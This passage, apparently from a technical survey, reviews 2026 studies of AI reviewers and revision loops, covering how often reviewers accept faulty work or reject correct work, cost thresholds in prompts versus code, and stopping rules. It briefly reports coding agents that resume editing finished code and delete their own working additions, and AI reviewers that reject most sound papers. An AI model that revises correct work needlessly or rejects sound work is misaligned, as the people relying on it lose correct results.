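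Most failures came after the agents had opened the faulty file. Across six leading models, 95.6 percent of runs opened the file, 80.2 percent commented on it and 56.2 percent identified the bug. The agents spent 75 percent of their turns reading and searching, and only 8 percent running code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both described what the condition was supposed to do. Running the code might have exposed the error. In another case, Claude Opus 5 ran the program and found that it worked on only two of nine web pages, a bug that other models missed.

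The best agent found 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged, but only 64.2 percent of those discovered afterwards. Some bugs seem to be hard for both humans and agents to find, so their approvals are not independent evidence. Some misses may not be the agent's fault, because when the researchers checked 40 of the benchmark's bugs by hand, they judged three to be invalid or impossible to detect from the information available.

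### Equal accuracy with opposite errors

*What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Ming Jin, 2026) tested AI reviewers of scientific papers on 24 papers that conferences had accepted and 24 that they had rejected. If we treat the conference's decision as correct, we can calculate the two error rates.

Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy, 56.9 and 57.6 percent. The first, running on Claude Opus, rejected 65.3 percent of the accepted papers and approved 20.8 percent of the rejected ones. The second, running on GPT-4o, rejected 36.1 percent of the accepted papers and approved 48.6 percent of the rejected ones. With half the papers in each group, the second system gives the lower loss when the two errors cost the same. The first is better once a false acceptance costs about 1.05 times as much as a false rejection. Above a ratio of about 1.7, rejecting every paper is better than following either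 system.

A third set-up rejected 97 percent of the accepted papers and almost all of the rejected ones. It found 68 percent of the faults that had led to the rejected papers being turned down. But it treated 49 percent of its objections to accepted papers as grounds for rejection, compared with 52 percent for rejected papers. Although many of the objections were valid, an orchestrator would learn very little from this reviewer's severity ratings about which papers were sound.

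The verdicts in this study are unreliable because most of the systems wrote reviews without recommending a decision. Jin inferred the decision from the review's tone, counting ambiguous reviews as rejections. Across other raters and methods applied to one run of the GPT-4o system, the share of accepted papers it approved ranged from 46 to 100 percent. Operators can most safely avoid this problem by requiring an explicit verdict.

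### Stating the costs in the prompt

If wording can move a reviewer's threshold, one could state the costs in the prompt and let the reviewer decide. Kudum and colleagues tested this with 360 issues from Python projects. For each issue they selected two patches by the same coding agent, one that had passed the project's tests and one that had failed, for 720 patches in all. The reviewers were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral Medium 3.5 and GPT-5.5. Each gave 3,948 responses, 15,792 in total. The reviewers saw the issue, the patch and some of the surrounding code, but had no tools.

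The main comparison used the 400 patches in the test set. Each reviewer judged every patch under two prompts, giving a probability that the patch would fail and a decision. Both prompts contained the same evidence, including a warning or an all-clear from a separate model called the monitor, and differed in only two lines. In one prompt, accepting a failing patch cost the same as rejecting a good one, and the reviewer was told to reject at a failure probability of 0.5 or more. In the other, accepting a failing patch cost 10 times as much as rejecting a good one, and the threshold was about 0.09.

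Changing the costs should alter the decision but not the probability, since the patch is the same. Yet the reported probabilities moved by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the reviewer. GPT-5.5 reported the same probability under both prompts for only 8.5 percent of the patches.

Some of that movement is random, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. To measure this randomness, the researchers repeated some calls unchanged. The table compares the two kinds of movement, in percentage points, on 40 matched cases for each reviewer.

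| Reviewer | Costs changed | Same prompt repeated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 17.4 | 15.4 | 2.0 |
| Grok | 9.0 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Mistral | 11.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.4 | 10.5 | 4.9 |

The excess is clear for three reviewers, but DeepSeek's could be due to chance. The headline range of 13.6 to 16.9 points therefore greatly overstates the effect of stating costs. The subtraction probably understates it, because a steady shift in already noisy answers cancels some of the random changes and so adds less than its full size to the average movement. A larger set of 160 matched cases gives stronger evidence of an effect on DeepSeek, whose average estimate fell by 6.8 points, more than chance would readily explain.

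When the stated cost of a bad approval rose, three of the four reviewers rated the patches as safer. The direction of this shift is more worrying than its size. In those 160 cases, Mistral's average estimate fell by 7.9 points and GPT-5.5's by 9.6, while Grok's barely changed.

The reviewers' decisions were correspondingly poor. The next table shows the average loss per issue under the 10 to 1 costs. Rejecting both patches loses exactly 1, because one of them is always good.

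| Reviewer | Reviewer's own decision | Code applies the threshold to the 10:1 estimate | Code applies the threshold to the equal-cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

All four reviewers had a higher loss than a program that rejects everything. GPT-5.5 did worst, and its loss of 3.74 means that it accepted at least 27 percent of the failing patches. It understood the rule, since 97 percent of its decisions agreed with the threshold and its own stated probability, but the probabilities of failure it stated were too low.

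The last two columns isolate this problem, because code applies the same threshold in both and only the prompt that produced the estimates differs. Estimates from the equal-cost prompt gave a lower loss for every reviewer, but mainly because they led to approval of at most 2.25 percent of the patches under the strict threshold. None of the four reviewers achieved a lower loss than rejecting every patch.

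Mistral's answers suggest one way the policy can affect the estimate. In a group of cases where the evidence included an all-clear, it reported the exact threshold printed in the prompt as its probability 37 times out of 80, and it rejected the patch each time. It never gave that number when the prompt didn't contain it. Mistral may have copied the figure, or it may have decided to reject and then chosen a probability to match. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also doesn't show whether the costs or the printed threshold mattered more, because the two always changed together.

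### Applying the costs in code

Kudum and colleagues then separated the two jobs. They asked the reviewer only for the probability of failure, without mentioning costs, a threshold or a decision. A program adjusted this estimate using 160 other issues with known results, combined it with the monitor's score and applied the cost threshold.

With equal costs, this design accepted between 57.5 and 67.5 percent of the patches and lost 0.69 to 0.85 per issue. This was a modest improvement, about 0.07 on average, over using the reviewer's adjusted estimate alone. Compared with a single prompt that asked for everything, the design reduced the loss from 0.97 to 0.80 for DeepSeek and by 0.01 or 0.02 for GPT-5.5, but slightly increased it for Grok and Mistral. Separation matters most when the costs are very unequal, because the single prompt performed badly in those cases.

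At 10 to 1, the separated design still accepted no patches. It avoided the heavy losses of the single prompt only by accepting nothing, which a program with no reviewer could also have done.

The estimates weren't good enough to support an approval. Given a good and a bad patch for the same issue, GPT-5.5's risk estimates favoured the good one 73.5 percent of the time. DeepSeek's and Mistral's did so about 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the monitor's score helped the weaker reviewers, but mainly by replacing their estimates. For three of the four, the monitor's score alone was at least as accurate as the combination. More complicated ways of combining the scores gave no reliable gain.

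Separating the estimate from the stated costs keeps the costs from distorting it and lets an operator change them without running the reviews again. But it can't add information that the reviewer doesn't have. If no work gets accepted under this design, the operator needs better evidence, such as test results, rather than a more carefully worded prompt.

A further experiment supports doing the arithmetic in code. Each reviewer received a warning or an all-clear, was told how reliable it was, and gave a revised probability. The probability calculated with Bayes' rule was more accurate than the reviewer's own in 11 of 12 comparisons. On average, DeepSeek reported a *lower* risk after a warning than after an all-clear.

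In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in question answering. They told models the penalty for a wrong answer, between 0.1 and 100 points, and let them answer or abstain. The models hardly ever abstained, however high the penalty, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. When a program applied the right threshold to the models' stated confidence, all ten scored better on a set of very hard questions at penalties of 10 or more. Their scores were still negative, though, while always abstaining would have scored zero. As in the code-review study, applying the threshold avoided most of the loss, but the confidence estimates were still not good enough to act on.

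They found that average confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose, so the costs apparently didn't distort it. This seems to contradict Kudum and colleagues, but an average can hide changes in individual cases. Grok's average estimate of patch failure moved by only 0.1 points, although its estimates for individual patches moved much more. The tasks also differ, and a model may behave differently when judging its own answer than when judging another agent's code.

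*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses a similar test to separate two mistakes. A model may change its stated belief when it sees the decision, or it may keep the belief but apply the costs wrongly. The paper reports that models without special training fail even in simple decisions between two actions. Applying the threshold in code removes the second mistake. To prevent the first, the reviewer must also give its estimate before seeing the costs.

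*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained for one penalty did better than an external threshold when penalties were high. A single model given the penalty in its prompt responded to it only weakly. An operator with fixed costs and plenty of training data might therefore do better with a reviewer trained for those costs, but would have to train another if the costs changed.

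### How far these results carry over

The finding that nothing was worth approving at 10 to 1 depends heavily on the sample's artificial base rate of 50 percent. If 90 percent of an author's patches were good, approval would need evidence favouring success by just over 1.1 to 1, instead of more than 10 to 1. The same reviewers might then justifiably approve many patches. The comparison between the two prompts is less sensitive to the base rate, because both prompts were used on the same patches.

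The pairing is also artificial because every issue had exactly one good patch and one bad one, all from a single coding agent. In real use, an agent will produce only bad patches for some issues, and their defects may be the hardest to see.

The reviewers probably gave worse estimates because they lacked tools. The gains from Jin and Chen's filter suggest that a reviewer able to run the patch can get much stronger evidence. But it might not collect much of that evidence, since the agents in CRBugBench rarely ran anything.

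Labels taken from tests can also be wrong. Kudum and colleagues found an issue whose tests rejected a legitimate alternative solution, and a pair of patches with identical working code but opposite labels. Crupi and colleagues checked a benchmark of 460 programming problems and found that the reference solution failed the tests for 59 of them. For another 27, a function that did nothing or only returned a fixed value passed the tests.

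Such errors matter most at strict thresholds. At 10 to 1, a reviewer can justify approving a group of patches only if fewer than about 1 in 11 fail. If the tests wrongly failed more than that share of good patches, even a perfect reviewer would appear to have nothing worth approving. Nobody has measured that share for these 720 patches, so we don't know how much label errors contributed to the result.

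Tests on fixed work also leave out the author's response, so they can't show how much harm a false rejection does or whether a justified one leads to a repair. When Jin and Chen's models correctly rejected faulty code, they described the symptom correctly at least 91 percent of the time but named the right type of bug only 38 to 75 percent. An author who follows the wrong diagnosis may change the wrong part of the program.

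The error rates were measured on drafts the author wrote without seeing the reviewer's objections, and they may change once the loop is running. The author writes a revised draft partly to satisfy this reviewer, so defects the reviewer can recognise become rarer while those it can't recognise remain. The false acceptance rate in the second round could therefore be higher than the rate measured on first drafts.

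## Experiments on revision: repairs gained and correct work damaged

An author that receives an objection may fix the fault, spoil correct work, replace one mistake with another or return the work unchanged. Experimenters have to grade every piece before and after the revision to find out how often each happens. The change in overall accuracy gives only the difference between repairs and damage, so a gain of two points in 100 pieces could mean two repairs and no damage, or 20 repairs and 18 spoiled pieces.

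Some papers report damage as a share of all the work, which makes it look small when little of the work was correct to begin with. The rates below follow the definitions of α and β, and many come from dividing the papers' published counts.

### What happened after each rejection

Tanveer graded every revision in the olympiad experiment. The author model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models. The three reviewers were the author model itself; gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized open model; and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems.

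| | Self-review | Second model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| … that became correct | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| … that changed to another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| … that stayed the same | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Correct answers rejected (of 52) | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| … that became wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| … that stayed the same | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

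The author model repaired 22 percent of the wrong answers it had rejected in self-review and 44 percent of those the second model had rejected. It also spoiled 17 percent of the correct answers it had rejected in self-review. The second model rejected only one correct answer, too few to give a damage rate. Review by the second model gained 12 points over no review, which is statistically clear. Self-review gained six points, but that gain could be chance, and so could the difference between the two kinds of review.

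Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's capability determines which answers it rejects, but finds much less clear evidence that it determines how well the author repairs them. The evidence on rejection is strong. Self-review rejected 17 correct answers that the second model accepted, while the second model rejected no correct answers that self-review accepted. The evidence on repair is weaker. When the author changed an answer, whether it was originally wrong or correct, the result was right 26 percent of the time after self-review and 50 percent after the second model's review. The sample is too small to rule out a real difference. Self-review flagged 14 more wrong answers than the second model but led to three fewer repairs, which suggests that its critiques were less useful.

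The reviewers also came from different model families, so the experiment can't separate capability from the benefit of a different point of view. They all saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which may have caused some of the false objections.

The author changed 17 to 7 because the reviewer argued, plausibly but wrongly, that 17 sets of three points need not give 17 different circles. On another problem, the reviewer quoted a formula for placing bishops on a chessboard without justifying it. The formula gives 42, but the right answer is 38.

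The author changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers that self-review rejected, but only three of the 18 correct ones. Of the answers it returned unchanged, 63 percent were correct, compared with 26 percent of its changed answers. When an author keeps its answer after an objection, that may therefore be useful evidence for the orchestrator, though this result comes from one model and 59 rejections.

The author changed three of the 18 correct answers and got all three wrong. If it had changed all 18 and got every one wrong, final accuracy would have been 43 percent, below the 52 percent without review.

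Review also at least doubled the number of tokens used per problem. Tokens are the word fragments that providers count to measure and charge for a model's work. An unreviewed answer used 668. Self-review added 1,539 per problem, or about 25,600 for each extra correct answer. Review by the second model added 2,844 per problem, or about 23,700 for each extra correct answer. Review by the weak model added 685 per problem and changed no final answers.

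### Damage from problems that did not exist

False objections did more harm in a larger experiment on self-review. In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave five models 1,025 college-level materials science problems. Each model answered, looked for flaws in its answer, and then revised it, without being told whether the first answer was right.

Revision worsened 342 answers and improved 233, which lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. About 67 percent of the first answers were correct, so revision damaged about 10 percent of the correct answers and repaired about 14 percent of the wrong ones. Accuracy fell despite the higher repair rate because there were about twice as many correct answers as wrong ones.

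In 69.6 percent of the damaging revisions, the model had criticised a correct answer for a problem that did not exist. Another 8.7 percent came from needless changes to rounding or precision, and 6.9 percent from new calculation errors. Most of the damage began with the review, so a more careful reviser that still trusted the critique would have prevented only a small part of it.

When the first and final answers were both wrong, the model had most often repeated its first answer (56.1 percent of these cases). Many revisions were therefore attempts to fix defects that self-review could not fix.

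### Forced rounds and stopping on success

In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) tested models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. A loop ran each program written for HumanEval's 164 exercises against that exercise's tests and passed any error message to a reviser. One version of the loop stopped as soon as a program passed, while the other kept revising even after a pass.

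| Author and reviser | Solved at first | Solved after up to three rounds, stopping on success | Net change in each forced round | Initially correct programs broken without stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, revised by Llama 3B | 69 | 99 | −6, −7, −22 | 62% |
| Llama 3B, revising its own work | 76 | 93 | −7, −9, −13 | 43% |
| Qwen 1.5B, with Llama 3B diagnosing and revising | 78 | 102 | −10, −14, −14 | 58% |
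| Qwen Coder 3B, revising its own work | 132 | 136 | −7, −10, 0 | 14% |

Eleven of the twelve forced rounds broke more programs than they fixed, and the twelfth fixed as many as it broke. The same revisers increased the number of working programs when the loop stopped on success, because they then revised only failing programs. These results come from single runs, which scored higher than the five-run averages. On average, revision with stopping raised Llama's success rate from 46.7 to 57.3 percent.

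The repair rate fell quickly. In the first configuration, revision fixed 22 of 95 failing programs in the first round, 7 of the remaining 73 in the second and 1 of the remaining 66 in the third.

Revision could not lower the score of the version with stopping, because the tests that stopped the loop also decided the score. In effect, its reviewer never made a mistake. The best reviewers in Jin and Chen's experiments on HumanEval rejected 26 percent of correct programs. A reviewer with that error rate would send about 18 of the 69 initially correct programs to the first reviser. At the 62 percent break rate, the reviser would break about 11 of them, half as many as the first round repaired.

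### The effect of initial accuracy

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, 29 open models reconsidered their own answers without new information. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. Two of the results show that the change in accuracy depends heavily on the share of answers that were correct at the start.

Llama-3.1-8B answered 230 of 1,319 school mathematics problems correctly. Revision repaired 381 of the 1,089 wrong answers and spoiled 44 of the correct ones, so accuracy rose by 25.5 points. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B answered 2,921 of 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions correctly. Revision repaired 122 of the 349 wrong answers and spoiled 159 of the correct ones, so accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

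The repair rate was 35 percent in both cases. The larger model's damage rate was lower, at 5.4 percent against 19.1 percent, but it had many more correct answers that revision could damage. The next table applies these rates to other starting accuracies and gives the change in percentage points.

| Correct before revision | Repair 35%, damage 5.4% | Repair 35%, damage 19.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +26.9 | +24.2 |
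| 50% | +14.8 | +7.9 |
| 90% | −1.4 | −13.7 |

With a damage rate of 5.4 percent, revising 100 answers repairs 28 and spoils about one if 20 were initially correct, but repairs 3.5 and spoils about five if 90 were. The break-even belief for these repair and damage rates is about 0.87, so revision helps when initial accuracy is below that and hurts when it is above.

The smaller model's gain probably overstates its skill at finding mistakes in reasoning. Its first-round accuracy was 17 percent, while Yang and colleagues measured 71 percent for the closely related Llama3-8B on school mathematics. Some of the 381 repairs may have fixed answers that were cut short or badly formatted. The arithmetic would still hold, but an operator whose author already gives complete, readable answers should not expect a 35 percent repair rate.

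### Experiments in which revision gained more than it lost

Self-review works much better when a model can check the answer directly. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles in which they had to find true and false values that satisfy every part of a formula. Finding such values can be hard, but checking them only requires going through the formula part by part. All five models improved, by between 3 and 30 points. They repaired at least half of their wrong answers and spoiled at most 6 percent of their correct ones.

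The same models also improved on the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but for a different reason. Their scores rose by 1 to 7 points, although only two of the five gains were statistically significant, and they changed between 27 and 77 percent of their correct answers to wrong ones. Mistral Large, for example, began with 9.5 percent correct and lost nearly two thirds of those answers, but corrected a tenth of its wrong answers and finished at 12.5 percent. Random switching between the options might produce a similar gain. An operator who saw only the net gain could easily mistake it for evidence of reliable correction.

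*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) combined revision with voting. A model made eight attempts at a mathematics problem, put each through four rounds of critique and correction, and submitted the most common final answer. A small Qwen model scored 58.0 percent on MATH-500 this way, compared with 29.4 percent for a vote among eight unrevised attempts. With revision, the score of a stronger Qwen model trained for mathematics rose from 79.0 to 81.6 percent.

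Individual corrections were unreliable, and many of the bad ones did not show in the voted result. The comparison also favours revision, because each round used three more calls to the model and Bilal and colleagues did not give the plain vote the same amount of computation. The small model still reached 55.6 percent without the critique step, so nearly all of its gain came from reworking its solutions rather than from criticism.

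*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) found that models corrected far more errors when told what was wrong with their reasoning than when told only that their answer was wrong. The test used questions about cause and effect that the models had answered wrongly. GPT-5.2 recovered 24.5 percent of the cases when told only that its answer was wrong, and 77.6 percent when a critique identified the flaw in its causal reasoning, such as confusing a correlation with the effect of an intervention. GPT-4 Turbo's recovery rate rose from 31.4 to 90.5 percent.

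These are repair rates for answers already known to be wrong, so they leave out any harm to correct answers. In a separate test, critiques written in an authoritative tone did more harm than good for GPT-3.5 and a Gemini model but helped stronger models.

### What separates gains from losses

The table brings together the experiments with a single revision. Tanveer's rates cover only the rejected answers, and the others cover every answer.

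| Experiment | Correct at first | Repair rate | Damage rate | Net change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanveer, self-review | 52% | 22% | 17% | +6 |
| Tanveer, second model | 52% | 44% | 0 of 1 | +12 |
| Zhang, Jia and colleagues, materials science | 67% | 14% | 10% | −2.1 |
| *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, school mathematics | 17% | 35% | 19% | +25.5 |
| *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reading | 89% | 35% | 5% | −1.1 |
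| Stav and colleagues, logic puzzles | 35–97% | 50–100% | 0–6% | +3 to +30 |
| Stav and colleagues, expert questions | 10–34% | 10–19% | 27–77% | +1 to +7 |

The logic puzzles stand out because revision repaired a high share of wrong answers and damaged few correct ones, perhaps because the answers are easier to check. In materials science, checking an answer often takes the same knowledge as producing it, so a model that lacks the knowledge will struggle with both. Stav and colleagues also found that, within a varied set of reasoning tasks, revision tended to help more on those that two other models rated as easier to verify.

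Running code provides a check that doesn't depend on the model's own judgement, but its usefulness for repair depends on how specifically it identifies the error. In McAndrews's HumanEval experiments, the reviser fixed 50 to 67 percent of programs that failed because they used an undefined name, an error that Python reports explicitly. When a test showed only that the result was wrong, the reviser fixed 4 to 24 percent. A failed test is good evidence for rejecting a program, but it may not help the reviser much in repairing it.

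Author models respond strongly to the loop's messages about their work. In an experiment in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, each model received a message that correctly stated whether its first answer was right. The models kept 97 to 99.9 percent of their correct answers. Some of the damage in ordinary self-review therefore comes from models having to guess whether their answers need changing.

A prompt that presumes an error can lead a model to change correct answers. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* tested five revision instructions on 11 models, starting from the same first answers to reading questions. Average accuracy fell under all five instructions, but it fell least when the instruction neutrally asked for a quick check and told the model to keep its answer unless the passage contradicted it. Stronger encouragement to switch added more damage than repairs. An orchestrator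 that forwards an uncertain objection should therefore let the author reply that the work is already correct.

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), different models revised identical drafts in response to exact feedback. On drafts that failed at first, switching the reviser changed the success rate by 45 to 77 percentage points, while switching the model that wrote the draft made little difference. McAndrews likewise found that a 3-billion-parameter reviser did as well with a smaller model's first drafts as with its own.

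A stronger author may spoil less of its correct work when revising, as the specialised coding model did in McAndrews's experiment, but it also leaves fewer defects to repair, so its strength can raise or lower the value of revision. Task difficulty has similar effects. In materials science, revision lowered scores by 2.6 points on easy questions and by 1.1 on hard ones, where the models had fewer correct answers to lose.

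Most of these damage rates come from models reviewing their own work. Among these experiments, only Tanveer's compares self-review with review by other models on the same first answers, and the second model was much less likely to raise a false objection than the model reviewing itself. The self-review rates therefore may not apply when an operator uses an independent reviewer.

A fresh session may provide some of the same independence without a second model. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, which included code, documents and presentation scripts. A review in a new session found errors more accurately than a second review in the session that had produced the work. But it was not clearly better than a single review in the original session, and the study measured detection but not revision.

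### From short answers to large code changes

A single revision to a large code change can repair one part and break another, whereas a numerical answer is either right or wrong and is replaced completely. The formula for the net result still holds for code if an operator can grade the whole change as acceptable or not, but the repair and damage rates measured on short answers may not apply.

*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparable figures. An agent running GPT-5.5 wrote patches for 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, then inspected and revised them using a set of verification procedures. It could not run tests. Of the original patches, 407 passed the benchmark's tests. Revision repaired eight of the 93 failures and damaged two of the 407 successes, giving a repair rate of 8.6 percent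 and a damage rate of 0.5 percent.

That damage rate is far below the rates for most short answers, and revision gained 1.2 points even though 81 percent of the patches already passed. But the difference between eight gains and two losses could be chance, and the true damage rate could plausibly be as high as 1.8 percent, which would cancel nearly all of the gain. The experiment also didn't test ordinary review on the same patches for comparison. In a separate set of 44 tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, 33 patches passed before review, 33 after guided review and 32 after ordinary review.

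Both damaged patches still passed all the benchmark's tests of existing behaviour. One revision had removed part of the original fix, and the other had added a variable that the program read before giving it a value. Zhai and colleagues' tracking record had listed both as solved. An operator who checks only whether old features still work would miss this kind of damage.

The tests also provide little information about the other changes. The agent altered 86 of the 405 patches that passed both before and after revision. Zhai and colleagues judged that 60 of these changes addressed possible faults in the original patch, but they based most of these judgments on reading the code. A pass-or-fail label therefore misses some improvements and some harm.

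Counting broken tests gives a finer measure of damage. In *TDAD* (2026), a coding agent working on 100 tasks broke 6.08 percent of the tests that had passed before its changes. With a map of the tests that each change could affect, it broke 1.82 percent. Some of that reduction came from the agent producing no patch more often, on 26 percent of tasks instead of 14 percent.

Damage can also build up over a long series of changes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents carried out successive requests in 140 code repositories. In 44 percent of the first failures, the agent broke existing behaviour, usually behaviour it had added for an earlier request in a conversation it could no longer see. This figure is a share of first failures on requests for new features, so it does not measure how often review damages correct work. But a review loop that starts a new session each round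 has the same weakness, since a later revision can undo an earlier repair.

Compliance may also be a greater problem in longer work. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes coding agents that correctly identified their code as complete but resumed editing when prompted again. Some removed code they had added a few turns earlier. By contrast, Tanveer's author kept 15 of the 18 correct answers it was asked to reconsider. An author can defend a number as a definite answer, but it can find something to tidy or rewrite in almost any program.

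Long documents have a similar measurement problem. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), two people compared research papers written by a language model before and after revision. They agreed that the revision had improved 81 of 174 issues (47 percent) that a change to the text could fix. This rate covers only issues that reviewers had raised, so it can't show whether the revisions introduced faults elsewhere.

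Objections to code may be better founded than those in materials science. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, examined 27 cases in which recent Claude models had rejected a correct patch. Most of the objections were to behaviour that the project's official fix shares, so the reviewer had often noticed something real that the benchmark did not count as a defect. An author that acted on such an objection might improve the code or break a correct patch. The study did not involve revision, and none of these experiments on large code changes measured how often an author breaks a correct patch after a second agent raises a false objection.

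## Experiments comparing rules for when to stop

Repair and damage rates describe a single revision, but the stopping rule determines which pieces the author revises and how many times. The same author and reviewer can therefore produce very different results under different rules. Wu and colleagues made the widest comparison of these rules by saving the sequence of drafts for each problem and applying every rule to the same sequences.

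### Nine rules on the same drafts

The main test used 500 school mathematics problems and one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, as both author and reviewer. The reviewer voted eight times on each version, and the author could revise up to five times. The expected-gain rule in the last row calls for a revision only while the four-parameter model predicts more repair than damage.

| Rule | Version the loop returns | Correct | Average revisions in that version |
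|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | First draft | 70.0% | 0 |
| One forced round | Latest | 24.6% | 1 |
| Three forced rounds | Latest | 12.2% | 3 |
| Five forced rounds | Latest | 11.6% | 5 |
| First majority approval | First with at least 5 of 8 votes | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Confidence cut-off | First with at least 7 of 8 votes | 56.2% | 1.92 |
| Last majority approval | Last with at least 5 of 8 votes | 50.4% | 2.28 |
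| Most votes | Version with the most votes | 69.6% | 0.73 |
| Expected gain | First with no predicted gain from revising | 72.2% | 0.72 |

This setting is the stress test mentioned earlier, which Wu and colleagues designed to make revision harmful. The author worked from an altered copy of each problem while the reviewer saw the original. The test therefore shows how well each rule limits harm when revision goes wrong, but it provides little evidence of how much a loop can improve ordinary work.

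The expected-gain rule scored 60.6 points above five forced rounds, but only 2.2 points above accepting every first draft, a difference that could be due to chance (95 percent interval −0.4 to +4.8). Its 3.2-point lead over majority approval is statistically significant. The rule did worse, at 69.4 percent, when the researchers gave it the true error rates instead of estimates. The estimated rates made approvals look more trustworthy than they were, so the loop probably stopped sooner, which helps when revision is harmful.

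Requiring more votes made the result worse. If the eight votes were independent, a correct answer would fall short of a majority about 4 percent of the time and short of the seven-vote cut-off about 43 percent of the time. Each correct answer that fell short went to an author that spoiled most of what it revised. A strict cut-off protects users only if whatever handles the rejected work is unlikely to spoil it.

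The ranking changed in the favourable setting, where the researchers left the author's copy alone. Accepting the first draft gave 74.0 percent, the expected-gain rule 84.5 percent and five forced rounds 87.5 percent. Revising everything was fairly safe because the damage rate was near 2 percent. Forced revision led the expected-gain rule by six problems out of 200, and the comparison did not penalise the extra rounds.

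The forced rule, which ignores verdicts, still did badly with a better reviewer. With a specialised checking model whose J was 0.805, five forced rounds cut accuracy on school mathematics from 72.7 to 9.7 percent. The expected-gain rule with the true rates finished at 66.3 percent, also below the accuracy of the first drafts.

The expected-gain rule also missed a peak in the middle of a run. In the experiment described earlier, accuracy rose for two rounds before the researchers corrupted the author's copy. Stopping every problem after the second round would have given 86.7 percent accuracy. The rule reached 69.3 percent because it used rates from the first round, which could not reflect the later change.

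### A fallback that protects the first draft

The expected-gain rule needs estimates of the error rates, and these can be badly wrong. For such cases Wu and colleagues propose a fallback that uses only vote counts:

1. The first draft starts as the current best version, and the reviewer votes on it eight times.
2. The author revises the latest version, and the reviewer votes eight times on the result.
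3. The new version becomes the current best only if it has at least five more approvals than the old one.
4. After the last round, the loop returns the current best version, which may not be the latest.

If the first draft gets two approvals, a revision needs at least seven to replace it. No revision can replace a first draft that gets four, because that would take nine approvals and there are only eight votes. The orchestrator could therefore stop as soon as the current best has four approvals and skip the remaining rounds without changing the result.

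The table gives the percentage of correct results in seven settings. The middle four rows of mathematics results differ from the favourable case in using other models, harder problems or a corrupted copy of the problem.

| Setting | No revision | Five forced rounds | Expected gain | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, favourable | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen 3B, stress | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
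| Qwen 7B, stress | 87.5 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Mistral 7B, stress | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, stress | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 15.0 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
| Single tool calls | 81.2 | 37.2 | 78.2 | 81.0 |

The fallback helped most with Llama, whose verdicts barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. There, the expected-gain rule used misestimated error rates and fell to 22.3 percent, while the fallback kept 79.3 percent. The fallback also did slightly better in the main stress setting.

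The fallback lost the most in the favourable setting, where it scored 6.5 points below five forced rounds because it rejected many good revisions. With Mistral, it scored 2.0 points below no revision, a small but statistically clear loss. The results may also slightly overstate how well the fallback works, because Wu and colleagues chose the margin of five by trying every margin from zero to eight on these same seven settings.

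Neither adaptive rule beat the first draft in more than two of the seven settings. An operator comparing stopping rules should therefore include the option of never revising, since almost any rule would have looked excellent if compared only with five forced rounds.

### Stopping when the next improvement is not worth its cost

The fallback treats every vote count as something that may be wrong. When tests can measure quality directly, the orchestrator can keep the best version without requiring a margin and focus on whether another round is worth running. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) derives the best rule for this case.

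Let x be the best score so far, between 0 and 1. Let w be the value of a perfect score and c the cost of one more round. If the loop stops, it gains w·x. If it continues, it pays c and moves to a new best score x′, which cannot be lower than x because the loop keeps the old version. With at most N rounds, the value of being at score x after k rounds is

V_k(x) = max{ w·x, −c + E[V_(k+1)(x′)] }, with V_N(x) = w·x

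where E is the average over possible outcomes of the next revision. The first term is the value of stopping and the second is the value of continuing.

Hammar and colleagues prove that a single threshold is optimal in every round under two further conditions. A higher current score must never lead to a lower expected score after revision, and the expected improvement must shrink as the score rises. Once the score reaches the threshold it stays there, so the orchestrator has no reason to pay for a round in the hope that later rounds will be more productive. The comparison then reduces to one round, and the loop should stop when

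w·(E[x′] − x) ≤ c

With a fallible reviewer, this one-round comparison could end the loop too soon. Here the orchestrator has the exact score, so another verdict would add no information.

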